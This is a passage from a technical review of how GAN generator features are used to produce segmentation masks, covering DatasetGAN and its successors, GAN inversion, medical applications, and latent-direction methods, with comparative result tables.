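People have names for all these classes. To test whether the method depends on that, Tritrong and colleagues drew random shapes on a face, ignoring its parts and any visible edges, and trained the decoder on that one image. The decoder marked the corresponding regions on other people's faces. When a head turned, the regions stretched with it or went partly out of view.

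The evidence consists of pictures, with no score, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that the decoder had memorised where the shapes lay in the image. If it had, the shapes would have stayed in the same place when the head turned. The features must identify places on the face more finely than a list of parts such as nose and cheek would. This matters for explaining why a generator forms such features.

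### Getting a photograph into the generator

Both studies had to work around the fact that a generator cannot take a photograph as input. This requires either finding a latent code that reproduces the photograph or training a separate network on generated images.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define the first task as

z* = argmin ℓ(G(z), x)

where x is the photograph, G(z) is the image made from code z, and ℓ measures the difference between them, either in pixels or in the features of a recognition network. Because G is a deep network, the problem is not convex, and a search can stop at a poor solution. One can instead train an encoder to predict the code in a single step, but on faces, encoders sometimes lose details or even the person's identity. Hybrid methods refine the encoder's guess with a search. Xia and colleagues conclude that no existing method is both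 fast and accurate.

Even a perfect search fails if no code produces the photograph. Tritrong and colleagues used the search method of Karras and colleagues, which looks for a single code w shared by all layers, along with the generator's noise inputs. It adds random noise to w, in decreasing amounts, to explore more widely. The method recovers images made by StyleGAN2 almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real photographs differ clearly from the originals, even for photographs from the training set.

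A closer match is possible with a separate w for each layer. In a face generator with 18 such inputs, this gives the search 9,216 numbers to adjust instead of 512. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, used this larger space to make a face generator reproduce cats, dogs, paintings and cars. When they blended the codes of two such images, the intermediate images showed the outlines of human faces. They conjecture that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later ones cover it. If so, a decoder trained on these features might label part of a car door as a nose. Even with photographs of faces, shifting the image by 140 pixels or more could prevent the search from producing a valid face, and resizing or rotating it gave a blurred one.

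The choice of space is therefore a trade-off, since one shared w gives features of the kind the generator normally computes but may not match the photograph, while separate codes fit the photograph but may give abnormal features. Several studies found signs of such abnormality with closely fitted codes. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (Wulff and Torralba, 2020) found that the generator could reproduce the pixels of images unlike its training set, but a small change to the recovered code badly distorted the picture. In *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021), codes from an unrestricted search matched a face closely but could no longer be used to change its age, and a penalty on unusual codes restored some of that control. *Spatial Latent Representations in Generative Adversarial Networks for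 Image Generation* (2023) describes a large difference between the distributions of recovered and generated codes.

The features of an inverted photograph may thus differ from those of the generated images a decoder was trained on. For faces, Tritrong and colleagues did the reverse, training a decoder on inverted photographs and then using it to label 5,000 generated images. A UNet trained on those labels did nearly as well as the decoder, so the mismatch cannot be severe for aligned faces and a single shared w. Scoring the same decoder on hand-labelled generated faces would have shown how much inversion reduces its accuracy.

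Training a separate network on generated images avoids the search, but it limits the network to what the generator can produce. Flipping and scaling the images can make up for missing sizes and positions but not for missing kinds of object, such as hats, which the generator rarely produces. The IoU on photographs then depends on the generator's features, the decoder, the realism of the generated images and the second network, so a low score, like the one for number plates, could come from any of them.

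Either way, each category needs its own generator. Khani, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (2023) object in *SLiMe* that segmenting horses from ten labels first requires a large collection of horse photographs. Their method uses Stable Diffusion, which covers many categories and can process a photograph directly once noise is added. *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines Stable Diffusion's features with those of DINOv2, a recognition network trained without labels. It matches each pixel to the most similar pixels of one labelled image, with no further training. The table gives ordinary means over the classes.

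| Method | Labelled images | Faces | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tritrong and colleagues | 10 | 69.9 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Khani and colleagues | 1 | 69.6 | 61.6 | 56.4 |
| Khani and colleagues | 10 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| Dai and colleagues | 1 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 66.9 |

Dai and colleagues list 70.7 instead of 69.9 for the GAN method on faces because they use a neck score of 80.3, where Tritrong and colleagues have 72.8. The GAN method is most competitive on faces, where alignment makes the generator's task easiest, and furthest behind on cars. In practice, networks that accept photographs have largely replaced it. For example, *One-Shot Adaptive Segmentation For Scientific Images* (2026) uses DINOv3 features to locate the structures marked in one labelled image, then passes those locations to SAM, a general segmentation network, to draw the masks.

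## Producing labelled datasets with DatasetGAN and its successors

Galeev and colleagues labelled 20 generated images and used them to train an ordinary segmentation network, but only for large classes such as hair and cars. A year later, Zhang and colleagues introduced DatasetGAN, which follows the same steps with a simpler decoder and far more detailed labels, including 34 parts for a face. *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning*, a review of medical methods, calls DatasetGAN the most prominent generative approach to segmenting natural images.

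### Nineteen minutes per face

One experienced annotator outlined 16 faces, 16 cars, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms, all generated by StyleGAN. Each face took an average of 1,159 seconds, or about 19 minutes, compared with 74 seconds for the outline of the head alone. At that speed, 16 faces take about five hours and 10,000 would take over 3,200 hours.

The other categories were quicker to label, at 262 seconds for a bird, 484 for a cat and 629 for a bedroom. Photographs of real bedrooms took 1,583 seconds, because the annotator could recognise more objects in them (47.8 on average, against 37.8 in the generated ones). The generated bedrooms were only 256 × 256 pixels, which may account for some of the difference. Generated faces had about as many recognisable parts as real ones, but generated birds had fewer. The annotator complained that the birds' legs were often blurred or missing.

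### Ten classifiers and a vote

The decoder is a small three-layer network that classifies each pixel from that pixel's vector of 5,056 numbers, without using neighbouring pixels. It trains on a random sample of pixels that includes at least one from every labelled region. To reduce the effect of this sampling, Zhang and colleagues trained ten such classifiers and gave each pixel the class that most of them predicted.

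Because the classifiers are nonlinear, their success shows that the parts are easy to find from a few examples, but not that a linear classifier could separate them. In Tritrong and colleagues' test with one labelled face, a linear decoder did as well as one with two hidden layers. But that test had only ten classes, and finer parts may need the extra layers.

The ten classifiers also help to identify bad masks. Each one gives a pixel a probability for every class. If Pᵢ is the set of probabilities from classifier i, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, the disagreement at that pixel is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

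JS = H((P₁ + … + P₁₀)/10) − (H(P₁) + … + H(P₁₀))/10

Suppose five classifiers are certain that a pixel is nose and five are certain that it is cheek. Their average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each classifier's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If all ten give nose and cheek equal probability, both entropies are 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. The measure therefore detects conflicting answers but not shared uncertainty. Summing it over all pixels gives a score for the image.

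Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 images with masks and discarded the 10% with the highest scores. At 9 seconds per image, generating the set takes about 25 hours. Starting from ImageNet weights, they then trained DeepLabV3 on the remaining images and tested it on photographs.

### Results on photographs

They compared DatasetGAN with two other ways of using the same labelled images. For transfer learning, they retrained only the last layer of a network already trained to segment everyday photographs. The semi-supervised method also used the unlabelled photographs on which StyleGAN had been trained, which makes it a fairer baseline than the network in Galeev and colleagues' main comparison, which was trained without them. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

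| Test photographs | Classes | Labelled images | Transfer learning | Semi-supervised | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ADE20K) | 12 | 16 | 24.85 | 28.68 | 45.64 |
| Cars (ADE20K) | 5 | 16 | 44.92 | 45.07 | 57.77 |
| Cars | 20 | 16 | 33.91 | 44.51 | 62.33 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 8 | 16 | 62.83 | 63.36 | 70.01 |
| Faces | 34 | 16 | 45.77 | 48.17 | 53.46 |
| Birds | 11 | 30 | 21.33 | 25.04 | 36.76 |
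| Cats | 16 | 30 | 21.58 | 24.85 | 31.26 |
| Bedrooms | 19 | 40 | 22.52 | 30.15 | 36.83 |

DatasetGAN has the highest score in every row, with the largest lead on cars. The other methods may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on generated images and tested on real ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on 16 labelled photographs of ADE20K cars instead, their scores on the 12 parts rose to 29.71 and 34.82, still well below DatasetGAN's 45.64.

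The rows without a dataset name, along with birds, cats and bedrooms, each use only 20 test photographs, because no existing dataset had such detailed labels. A rare part may appear in just a few. Retraining only the last layer is a fairly weak form of transfer learning, so the semi-supervised column is the better comparison.

Most of the errors on photographs were in thin parts, such as wrinkles, whiskers and birds' legs, or in parts with no visible edge, such as a cat's neck. The generator drew birds' legs so badly that the synthetic birds had almost no leg labels. The decoder itself left wrinkles out of its masks, perhaps partly because only a few hundred of the 5,056 numbers come from maps fine enough to follow a wrinkle.

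### Twenty-five labels against 2,600

Zhang and colleagues also trained DeepLabV3 on all 2,600 labelled car photographs in ADE20K. On the 12-part test, DatasetGAN reached about the same score with 25 labelled images. On a simpler test with five parts, the result depended on where the photographs came from:

| Training labels | ADE20K cars | PASCAL cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 photographs | 59.41 | 54.31 |
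| 25 generated images | 57.71 | 55.65 |

The supervised network did better than the other on ADE20K, which it had trained on, but worse on PASCAL, which was new to both. Both differences are below two points, so the main finding is that using 25 labels gave nearly as good results as using 2,600.

De Mitri and colleagues describe DatasetGAN as comparable to fully supervised methods, but this comparison covers only cars. For birds, Zhang and colleagues tested the detection of key points on the body instead of segmentation masks. At the most lenient threshold, DatasetGAN located 60.6% of the points correctly, compared with 77.5% for the supervised network and 23.2% for transfer learning.

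### Dataset size, filtering and the choice of images

With 16 labelled cars, 3,000 synthetic images gave an mIoU of 43.34 on the 12-part test, 10,000 gave 44.60 and 20,000 gave 45.04. The gain probably levels off because the extra synthetic images contain no new human labels.

Filtering also had a modest effect. The score was 44.60 with no filter, 45.64 after dropping the most uncertain 10% of images, and 45.18 after dropping 20%. Later studies found little benefit from filtering, though Zhang and colleagues consider it important. In *HandsOff*, different amounts of filtering gave similar results on cars. In *Application of DatasetGAN in Medical Imaging* (2022), Fan, Anastasio and colleagues removed every flawed mask by hand from a set of synthetic chest scans, but the mIoU on real scans rose only from 0.547 to 0.563. A segmentation network seems to tolerate a fair number of bad masks among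 thousands of good ones.

The choice of images to label made a larger difference. Zhang and colleagues compared random selection, selection by a computer vision expert, and active learning. For active learning, they found images on which the ten classifiers disagreed, picked a varied group of these, and had the expert choose the most realistic.

| Labelled images | Random | Active learning | Expert |
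|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40.06 | 40.88 | 41.19 |
| 13 | 42.44 | 43.49 | 43.61 |
| 19 | 44.41 | 46.82 | 46.74 |

With seven images, the differences are smaller than the spread between random selections, which had a standard deviation of 1.32. With 19 images, careful selection adds over two points. Zhang and colleagues used the expert's choices in their main experiments, so the human effort includes looking through generated images as well as outlining them.

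Training on a single labelled image of a car gave a score of 33.92, which is higher than transfer learning reached with 16 labelled images of either kind and nearly as high as the semi-supervised method reached with 16 labelled photographs. The features of a part must already be similar from one car to another for its label to carry over, because a classifier cannot learn from one image how cars vary in colour, shape and viewpoint.

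### Labels from existing photographs

DatasetGAN requires someone to label generated images even if thousands of labelled photographs already exist. *HandsOff* avoids this by using GAN inversion to find latent codes from which StyleGAN2 can reconstruct each labelled photograph. An encoder estimates a separate code for each layer of the generator, and a search refines the estimate. *HandsOff* then pairs the generator's features for the reconstruction with the photograph's existing mask. It trains ten small classifiers on these pairs and follows DatasetGAN for the remaining steps.

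With 16 labels, *HandsOff* reached an mIoU of 0.781 on CelebAMask-HQ faces, compared with 0.701 for DatasetGAN. The features may not explain the improvement. *HandsOff* took its labels from the same dataset as the test photographs, so its training and test masks follow the same conventions, such as where a nose ends, whereas DatasetGAN's annotator used a different scheme. *HandsOff* also used StyleGAN2 instead of StyleGAN.

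The result also suggests that separate codes do not make the features very abnormal for faces, because classifiers trained on those features labelled ordinary generated images well. The quality of the fit mattered more for cars. Using the encoder's estimate alone gave an mIoU of 0.574, and 300 steps of refinement raised it to 0.668. A further 200 steps made the reconstructions more accurate but lowered the score slightly, to 0.659.

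*HandsOff* also helps explain the poor results for hats and eyeglasses in earlier experiments. Fewer than 5% of the photographs in CelebAMask-HQ contain either. Including more faces with glasses, while keeping the total at 50 labelled faces, raised the IoU for glasses by up to 0.40. The gain for hats was about 0.20. Overall accuracy fell only once the rare class appeared in about 70% of the labelled images, when the classifiers began to mark it where it was absent. The features therefore contained more information about these objects than classifiers trained on a random sample of faces could use. DatasetGAN's filter discards the most uncertain images, which tend to be those with rare objects, so *HandsOff* switched it off for these tests.

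Street scenes were harder. With 50 labelled photographs from Cityscapes, a set of pictures taken from cars, training only on synthetic images from *HandsOff* gave an mIoU of 0.549, compared with 0.575 for plain transfer learning. *HandsOff* scored higher than transfer learning, at 0.605, only when the final network also trained on the 50 photographs. GANs have difficulty generating realistic streets, and a good decoder cannot correct that.

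### Training the generator on masks as well

DatasetGAN leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) developed SemanticGAN at the same time, in *Semantic Segmentation with Generative Models*. SemanticGAN instead trains the generator to produce masks as well as images, adding a small output for the mask at each layer of StyleGAN2. One discriminator assesses images alone, and another checks whether an image and its mask look like a real labelled pair.

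Li and colleagues block the second discriminator's gradient from passing back through the image output, because it could push the generator to change its images to fit its masks. The gradient still reaches the layers that images and masks share, so the labels influence the features. This may improve the masks, but it makes SemanticGAN weaker evidence that a generator forms such features without labels.

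SemanticGAN segments photographs through inversion, and its main advantage is on images unlike those in its training set. Li and colleagues trained it on 1,500 labelled and 28,000 unlabelled face photographs, then tested it on 40 paintings and sculptures. It reached an mIoU of 0.663, compared with 0.642 for a DeepLab network trained with labels for all 28,000 photographs. On ordinary face photographs, DeepLab did slightly better, scoring 0.795 to SemanticGAN's 0.781.

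Li and colleagues also varied the amount of labelled and unlabelled data. The mIoU was 0.757 with 1,500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled faces, and 0.760 with 150 labelled and 28,000 unlabelled faces. Having about nine times as many unlabelled photographs made up for having a tenth of the labels, which suggests that much of the information the method uses to segment faces comes from learning to generate them.

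### Editing a photograph by redrawing its mask

*EditGAN* (Ling, Kreis and colleagues, 2021) used DatasetGAN's decoder to edit photographs by changing their masks, much as Xu and Zheng had done with their linear extractor. Ling and colleagues also saved the change in the latent code as an "editing vector", which can be added to the codes of other images. Searching for a new code takes about 11 seconds on one graphics processor, while applying a saved vector takes 0.4 seconds.

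To test this, they redrew the mask of one unsmiling face so that it smiled, saved the vector and applied it to 400 others. A separate classifier judged 91.5% of the results to be smiling. MaskGAN, an editing method trained on 30,000 labelled masks compared with 16 for EditGAN's decoder, reached 77.3%. StyleGAN2 Distillation reached 98.3% and preserved the person's identity better than both, but it relied on 30,000 images labelled for attributes such as smiling and needs a new network for each kind of edit.

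A mask specifies the outline of a part but not its colour or texture, which the generator has to fill in. Ling and colleagues turned a car into something like a station wagon and gave cats larger eyes than any in the training photographs. They mention busy city scenes as a difficult case.

### One generator for a thousand classes

*BigDatasetGAN* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2022) used BigGAN, which covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, instead of a separate generator for each category. One annotator labelled about five generated images per class, or roughly 5,000 in all, marking only the object and the background.

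Unlike DatasetGAN's, their decoder shrinks the long feature vectors, combines the layers in stages, and uses 3 × 3 convolutions, so it can draw on neighbouring positions. It also receives the class of the image. This design uses far less memory, but it makes good masks weaker evidence about the features at any single pixel. BigGAN also receives the class as an input, both during training and afterwards. It is trained without masks but, unlike StyleGAN, it uses class labels, and the name of the object comes from this input rather than from the features.

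A network trained on 22,000 of these synthetic images outperformed one trained on 2,000 hand-labelled images, and 220,000 images added about seven points more. A network that started from ordinary ImageNet training averaged 55.7 over seven tests on photographs when trained on the hand-labelled images, and 59.0 when trained on 100,000 synthetic ones. Thin objects such as bows were still difficult.

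Li and colleagues tried a second generator, VQGAN, whose synthetic images gave slightly better results on average. But VQGAN took about 15 seconds per image, while BigGAN took about 0.1 seconds. Two million images would take VQGAN almost a year on one processor, compared with 55 hours for BigGAN.

They also used the synthetic images to pretrain networks for other tasks. Synthetic masks seem to help most when real ones are scarce. With labels for 1% of a set of chest X-rays, or about seven images, the mIoU was 67.6, compared with 48.8 for the same method without the synthetic images. On larger sets of everyday photographs, the benefit was slight or absent. On Cityscapes, for example, the score went from 75.7 to 75.6.

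### Medical scans and the gap between generated and real images

Medical images suit these methods well because experts have to draw the masks and scans of the same organ have a similar layout. SemanticGAN learned to mark the lungs from nine labelled chest X-rays and 108,000 unlabelled ones. On X-rays from a source not used in training, its Dice score was 0.913, compared with 0.772 for the best rival method. It did less well when it learned to outline the liver from eight labelled CT scans and was tested on MRI scans, which look quite different. Its Dice score was then 0.557, compared with 0.257 for a UNet trained on the same CT labels.

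Fan and colleagues applied DatasetGAN itself to chest CT scans, using StyleGAN2. They trained the generator on 2,377 slices and labelled five organs in 30 generated images to train the ten classifiers. They checked 100 new masks by hand. In 74 of them, fewer than 1% of the pixels were wrong. Fifteen had larger errors, and in the remaining 11 more than a quarter of the pixels were wrong.

Next, they trained one segmentation network on 500 generated scans and another on 500 real ones, and tested both networks on both kinds of scan:

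| Training images | mIoU on generated scans | mIoU on real scans |
|---|---|---|
| 500 generated | 0.770 | 0.551 |
| 500 real | 0.459 | 0.799 |
| 490 generated, 10 real | 0.768 | 0.755 |
| 470 generated, 30 real | 0.770 | 0.780 |

Each network did much worse on the kind of scan it had not trained on. Removing bad masks hardly helped, so they cannot be the main reason. The generated scans must differ from real ones in some way that affects segmentation, even if the masks fit them well. Replacing ten generated scans with real ones closed most of the gap. There is no result for training on ten real scans alone, so it is unclear how much the remaining 490 generated scans contributed.

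Most of the masks were nearly perfect, so Fan and colleagues' low score of 0.551 is weak evidence that StyleGAN2's features distinguish the organs poorly.

A high score on photographs is more informative, because it requires both accurate masks and realistic images. DatasetGAN's results show that a small classifier can learn detailed parts from the features after a few hours of labelling, but they do not measure how accurate the masks are. Because DeepLabV3 was pretrained on ImageNet, it may do better than the decoder that labelled its training images, as Tritrong and colleagues' UNet did on some parts of the face. It may also do worse. SemanticGAN, trained with 150 labels, scored 0.760 on faces when it segmented photographs directly, but a DeepLab network trained on 20,000 of its synthetic images scored 0.705.

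Success on photographs also cannot show that the generator uses the information to produce images. Bau and colleagues' interventions remain the more direct evidence that it does.

### The move to diffusion models

By 2025 and 2026, most work on synthetic labelled images used diffusion models, which generate a wider range of scenes. According to *R&D* (2026), earlier GAN studies used mainly images of a single central object. *JoDiffusion* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer methods by whether the image or the mask comes first.

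The closest successors to DatasetGAN generate an image from a text prompt and then derive a mask from the model's internal values, often from maps of how strongly each position in the image relates to each word. Wang and colleagues point out that these maps are coarser than the image and often match words to the wrong positions, so the masks do not always fit.

Other methods start with a mask drawn by a person and generate an image to fit it. This makes the masks reliable but limits the layouts to those people have drawn. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes one such method, FreeMask, which generates more images for difficult masks and filters out regions where the image does not match the mask. *Diffusion-Guided Mask-Consistent Paired Mixing for Endoscopic Image Segmentation* (2025) similarly generates several new images of a real lesion from its mask.

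JoDiffusion generates the image and mask together from a text prompt. It compresses both into a shared form, adds noise, and learns to remove the noise from both at once. Small errors remain in the masks, so a final step gives each tiny region the most common class along its border. JoDiffusion learns from a large set of labelled photographs, so it can enlarge such a set but cannot work from only 16 labelled images. Because it trains on masks from the start, its output cannot show whether segmentation emerges without labels. *DualDiT* (2026) also generates images and masks together, but for eye scans.

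GANs are still used in medicine. *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*, a review, lists 26 studies that generated data for segmentation, and most of them used GANs. Because the review covers past work, it probably overstates GANs' share of new projects. One practical advantage of GANs here is that StyleGAN2 can learn from small datasets with adaptive discriminator augmentation. This technique randomly alters the images shown to the discriminator, and does so more often when the discriminator starts to memorise the training set. *Adaptive 3D Augmentation in StyleGAN2-ADA for High-Fidelity Lung Nodule Synthesis* uses StyleGAN2 for this reason, and Fan and colleagues used the same technique.

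Many of these medical GANs take a different approach from DatasetGAN. *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images* describes two common alternatives. The generator can produce the mask as an extra image channel, or one model can generate a mask and another can turn it into a scan. *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025) tried both with StyleGAN2. Both methods learn from real masks, so they need a labelled dataset from the start but don't need to extract a segmentation from the GAN's features.

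## Changing the latent code to reveal a mask

Several studies get masks from a generator without training a decoder. They change the latent code so that the generator outputs a mask instead of a photograph, or so that the object and background change colour differently enough for a simple rule to separate them. Most of these changes affect every layer at once, unlike Bau and colleagues' ablations, which switched off a few channels.

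### One offset for every bedroom

In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and colleagues looked for a fixed offset d to add to StyleGAN2's latent codes. If the generator produces an image of a bedroom from the code w, it should produce a mask of that bedroom's bed from w + d, and the same d should work for every bedroom. They found one such offset for each of five kinds of object. Other offsets produce depth maps, which give the distance to each pixel, and surface normals, which give the direction each surface faces.

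The search minimises

E[ℓ(G(w + d), P(G(w)))]

where P is an existing supervised network that computes the wanted map from an ordinary image. For masks, P is the segmenter EVA-2. The program generates a bedroom, gets the bed's mask from EVA-2, and generates a second image with d added to the code. It then adjusts d to make the second image more like the mask, and repeats this with a new bedroom. The loss ℓ squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Bhattad and colleagues used 2,000 generated bedrooms, though about 200 were enough to find a usable offset. One search takes less than two minutes, and the generator's weights stay fixed throughout.

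The offset has a separate part d for each layer, for a total of 7,168 numbers in a generator of 256 × 256 images. A layer's style is s = Aw + b, where w is the latent code and A and b are learned, so adding d to w changes the style to s + Ad. The term Ad is the same for every image and position, so it contains no information about where the bed is. If one offset gives the right outline for beds of different shapes in different places, the outline must come from the feature maps.

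Adding the offset resembles using a linear probe in that StyleGAN2 computes colours as weighted sums of channels, and the offset changes the weights. But the offset also changes all the earlier layers, whose effects pass through many nonlinear steps. A good mask is therefore not evidence that the original image's features are linearly separable.

The table gives the mIoU with EVA-2's masks, in percent. DPT is another supervised segmenter, which took no part in the search.

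| Object | StyleGAN2 with offset | DPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Window | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| Painting | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Pillow | 76.6 | 82.5 |
| Lamp | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 87.7 |

DPT's score shows how closely two good segmenters agree on these images, and StyleGAN2 comes within six points of it. The comparison slightly favours StyleGAN2, because EVA-2 both guided the search and produced the reference masks. But some of the published masks include lamps that EVA-2 missed, and the score counts those lamps as errors.

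The lamp score may also overstate how well the lamps are segmented. If the mIoU averages the IoU of the object with that of the rest of the image, as the name suggests, the latter is above 99%, since 99.3% of all pixels are correct. The IoU of the lamps alone would then be about 45%. Each offset gives a mask for one object, so labelling a whole bedroom would require one offset per class and a rule for pixels covered by several masks.

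### Depth, surface direction and lighting

For depth, Bhattad and colleagues used the network ZoeDepth as the reference. StyleGAN2's maps had an average error of 0.102, while four other supervised networks had errors between 0.124 and 0.139. StyleGAN2 had an advantage because its offset was fitted to ZoeDepth's own maps, including any quirks in how ZoeDepth scales distance, so the lower error does not show that it estimates depth better. For surface normals, StyleGAN2 did worse than the three networks in the comparison, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050. Bhattad and colleagues call the results effectively "zero-shot" because no weights change, but each offset depends on 2,000 maps from a supervised network.

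Another of their checks relies less on the reference network. An image is roughly the product of its albedo (the colour of the surfaces) and its shading (the light that falls on them). Bhattad and colleagues searched for an albedo offset and a shading offset separately, without requiring the two resulting maps to multiply to the image. In the published examples, the product of these maps was still closer to the image than the product of the reference network's maps.

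They also changed the lighting of 214 scenes in 16 ways and recalculated the normals, which lighting should not affect. The supervised networks' normals changed by about 8 degrees on average, and StyleGAN2's changed less. But the new lighting also came from latent offsets in the same generator, which may have made the test easier for StyleGAN2.

### Swapping left and right

As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that makes StyleGAN2 swap the left and right halves of the image, and they did not find one. If an offset could make StyleGAN2 produce any map, its masks would be little evidence that it encodes segmentation.

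The control is weaker than it looks because Ad is the same at every position, so an offset has no obvious way to move a lamp from one side of the room to the other, however the generator encodes lamps. A generator whose features had nothing to do with objects would probably fail the test too. A more informative control would repeat the search with each bedroom paired with another bedroom's mask. The best offset would then produce something like an average mask, and its score would show how much of the 90.4% for beds comes from their usual position.

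Bhattad and colleagues report that the offsets also do not reliably give the correct map for photographs recovered by GAN inversion. They attribute this to the inversion methods, and other studies had also found that latent codes fitted closely to a photograph respond abnormally to changes.

A search on StyleGAN-XL, a larger generator trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet, also gave poor results. Even with 10,000 generated images, the normals were only roughly right and lacked detail. Bhattad and colleagues suspected that the cause was the generator's different architecture or a latent space that is hard to control.

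Du and colleagues provide some evidence that the architecture is not the main cause. They trained a small correction to the layers that turn w into styles, using about 140,000 numbers, instead of an offset. On 500 images from StyleGAN2, the correction reduced one measure of error in the normals by about a half and another by about a third, compared with the fixed offset. It also worked on a StyleGAN-XL trained on faces, with an average error of 15 degrees. On the ImageNet version the error was 24 degrees, and the correction failed completely for albedo and shading. Du and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of that generator's images. However, the correction has 20 times as many adjustable numbers as an offset, so the training itself could have contributed more to the result.

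### A direction that removes the background

Other researchers looked for useful changes to the latent code without a supervised network to guide them. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, searched for directions whose effects on the image are easy to tell apart. For BigGAN, they used 120 directions. The program picks one of them, a, and a step length ε, and generates one image from z and another from z + εa. A second network receives both images and has to identify the direction and the step. Its loss is

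cross-entropy for the direction + 0.25 · |ε − predicted ε|

Training adjusts both the directions and the network. If two directions both change an object's size and colour, the network will confuse them, so training tends to give each direction a distinct effect, such as zooming or changing the light.

One of the resulting directions turned the background white and left the object almost unchanged. Voynov and Babenko made a mask by counting every pixel with a brightness below 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as part of the object. This rule would miss the white parts of an object. In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) later found a background-removal direction in BigGAN with a different search method, so the direction is unlikely to be an accident of one method. They learned it on images of bulbuls, a kind of bird, and it also worked on other classes.

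This segmentation is not fully unsupervised, because BigGAN depends on class labels and a person had to look through the directions to find the one that removes the background.

### Choosing the direction automatically

Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2021), in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, removed both kinds of supervision by using BigBiGAN, which was trained on ImageNet without class labels, and by replacing the person with a numerical test.

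The test relies on the idea that a useful direction changes the colours of an image in two distinct ways, one for the object and one for the background. For each of 120 directions, the program fits two colour maps, A₁ and A₂. Each computes a pixel's new red, green and blue values as weighted sums of the old ones plus constants, so the two maps have 24 numbers between them. If c is a pixel's colour before the shift and c′ its colour after, the error at that pixel is

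min(‖A₁(c) − c′‖, ‖A₂(c) − c′‖)

The program adjusts both maps to minimise the total error over many images. Whichever map fits a pixel better determines the pixel's region.

A low error is not enough, because a direction that darkens the whole image also fits well, with two nearly identical maps. Voynov and colleagues therefore kept the 70% of directions with the lowest errors and chose the one whose maps differed most. One of its maps lightens pixels and the other darkens them. The first raises a pixel with the value 0.5 in all three colours to at least 0.7 in each, and the second lowers it close to 0. Fitting the maps separately for each image gave nearly the same masks (an IoU of 0.86), so the direction acts consistently across images.

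The mask is the set of pixels that become brighter. The numerical test finds two regions but does not identify which one is the object, so the researchers make that choice. They discarded images where the mask covered more than half the picture and removed small stray patches from the remaining masks.

### Lightening the centre and darkening the border

Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models*, searched for the direction itself instead of choosing from a list. They wanted a direction v that changes the brightness of the object relative to the background without moving or reshaping anything. For a direction that lightens the object, the search minimises

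λ · L_edges − L_centre

L_edges measures how much the outlines in the picture change when the code moves from z to z + εv. A simple edge detector finds the outlines. L_centre adds up the brightness of the new image after multiplying each pixel by a weight, which falls from 1 in the middle to −1 at the border. This rewards a light centre and a dark border, on the assumption that photographers usually put the object in the middle. Reversing the sign of L_centre gives a direction that darkens the object. (The published formula reverses the sign of λ instead, which, taken literally, would reward changes to the outlines.)

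Lightening a plain disc in the middle of every picture would satisfy L_centre but add a new outline, which L_edges penalises. The penalty is lowest when the brightness changes along an existing outline.

The lightening and darkening directions are not exact opposites. In BigBiGAN their cosine similarity is −0.44, where −1 would mean opposite. The mask consists of the pixels that are lighter after the lightening shift than after the darkening one. On ECSSD, a set of 1,000 photographs with labelled objects, using both directions gave an IoU of 0.713, compared with 0.663 for lightening alone and 0.672 for darkening alone. The lightening result came from a search with shifts of length 2, and a search with shifts of length 6 gave only 0.349. A typical BigBiGAN code has a length of about 11.

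### Scores on photographs

Both groups then trained a UNet on generated images and their masks, and tested it on photographs. The table gives the IoU for the object. ECSSD, DUTS and DUT-OMRON are collections of everyday photographs in which people marked the most noticeable object. "Adapted" means Voynov and colleagues used BigBiGAN's encoder, a network that estimates the latent code of a photograph, to generate images similar to real photographs. For birds and flowers, the real photographs came from the training portion of the test dataset, and for the other sets they came from ImageNet.

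| Photographs | BigGAN (Voynov and Babenko) | BigBiGAN, unfiltered (Voynov and colleagues) | BigBiGAN, filtered (Voynov and colleagues) | BigBiGAN, filtered and adapted (Voynov and colleagues) | BigBiGAN (Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSSD | 0.648 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.684 | 0.713 |
| DUTS | 0.478 | 0.454 | 0.498 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| DUT-OMRON | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.453 | 0.464 | 0.509 |
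| Birds | – | – | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.664 |
| Flowers | – | – | 0.540 | 0.804 | 0.541 |

Voynov and colleagues conclude that a GAN's latent space can separate objects from backgrounds even if the GAN was trained without class labels. The scores support this, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Unfiltered BigBiGAN scores 2 to 6 points below BigGAN, but the BigGAN method already included filtering masks by size and choosing classes that suited the test photographs. Adapted BigBiGAN scores higher than BigGAN, but it uses an encoder, which BigGAN lacks. BigGAN also generates more realistic images, with an FID of 10.2 compared with 23.3 for BigBiGAN. Still, if the separation depended on labels, BigBiGAN could hardly reach similar scores with no labels and worse images.

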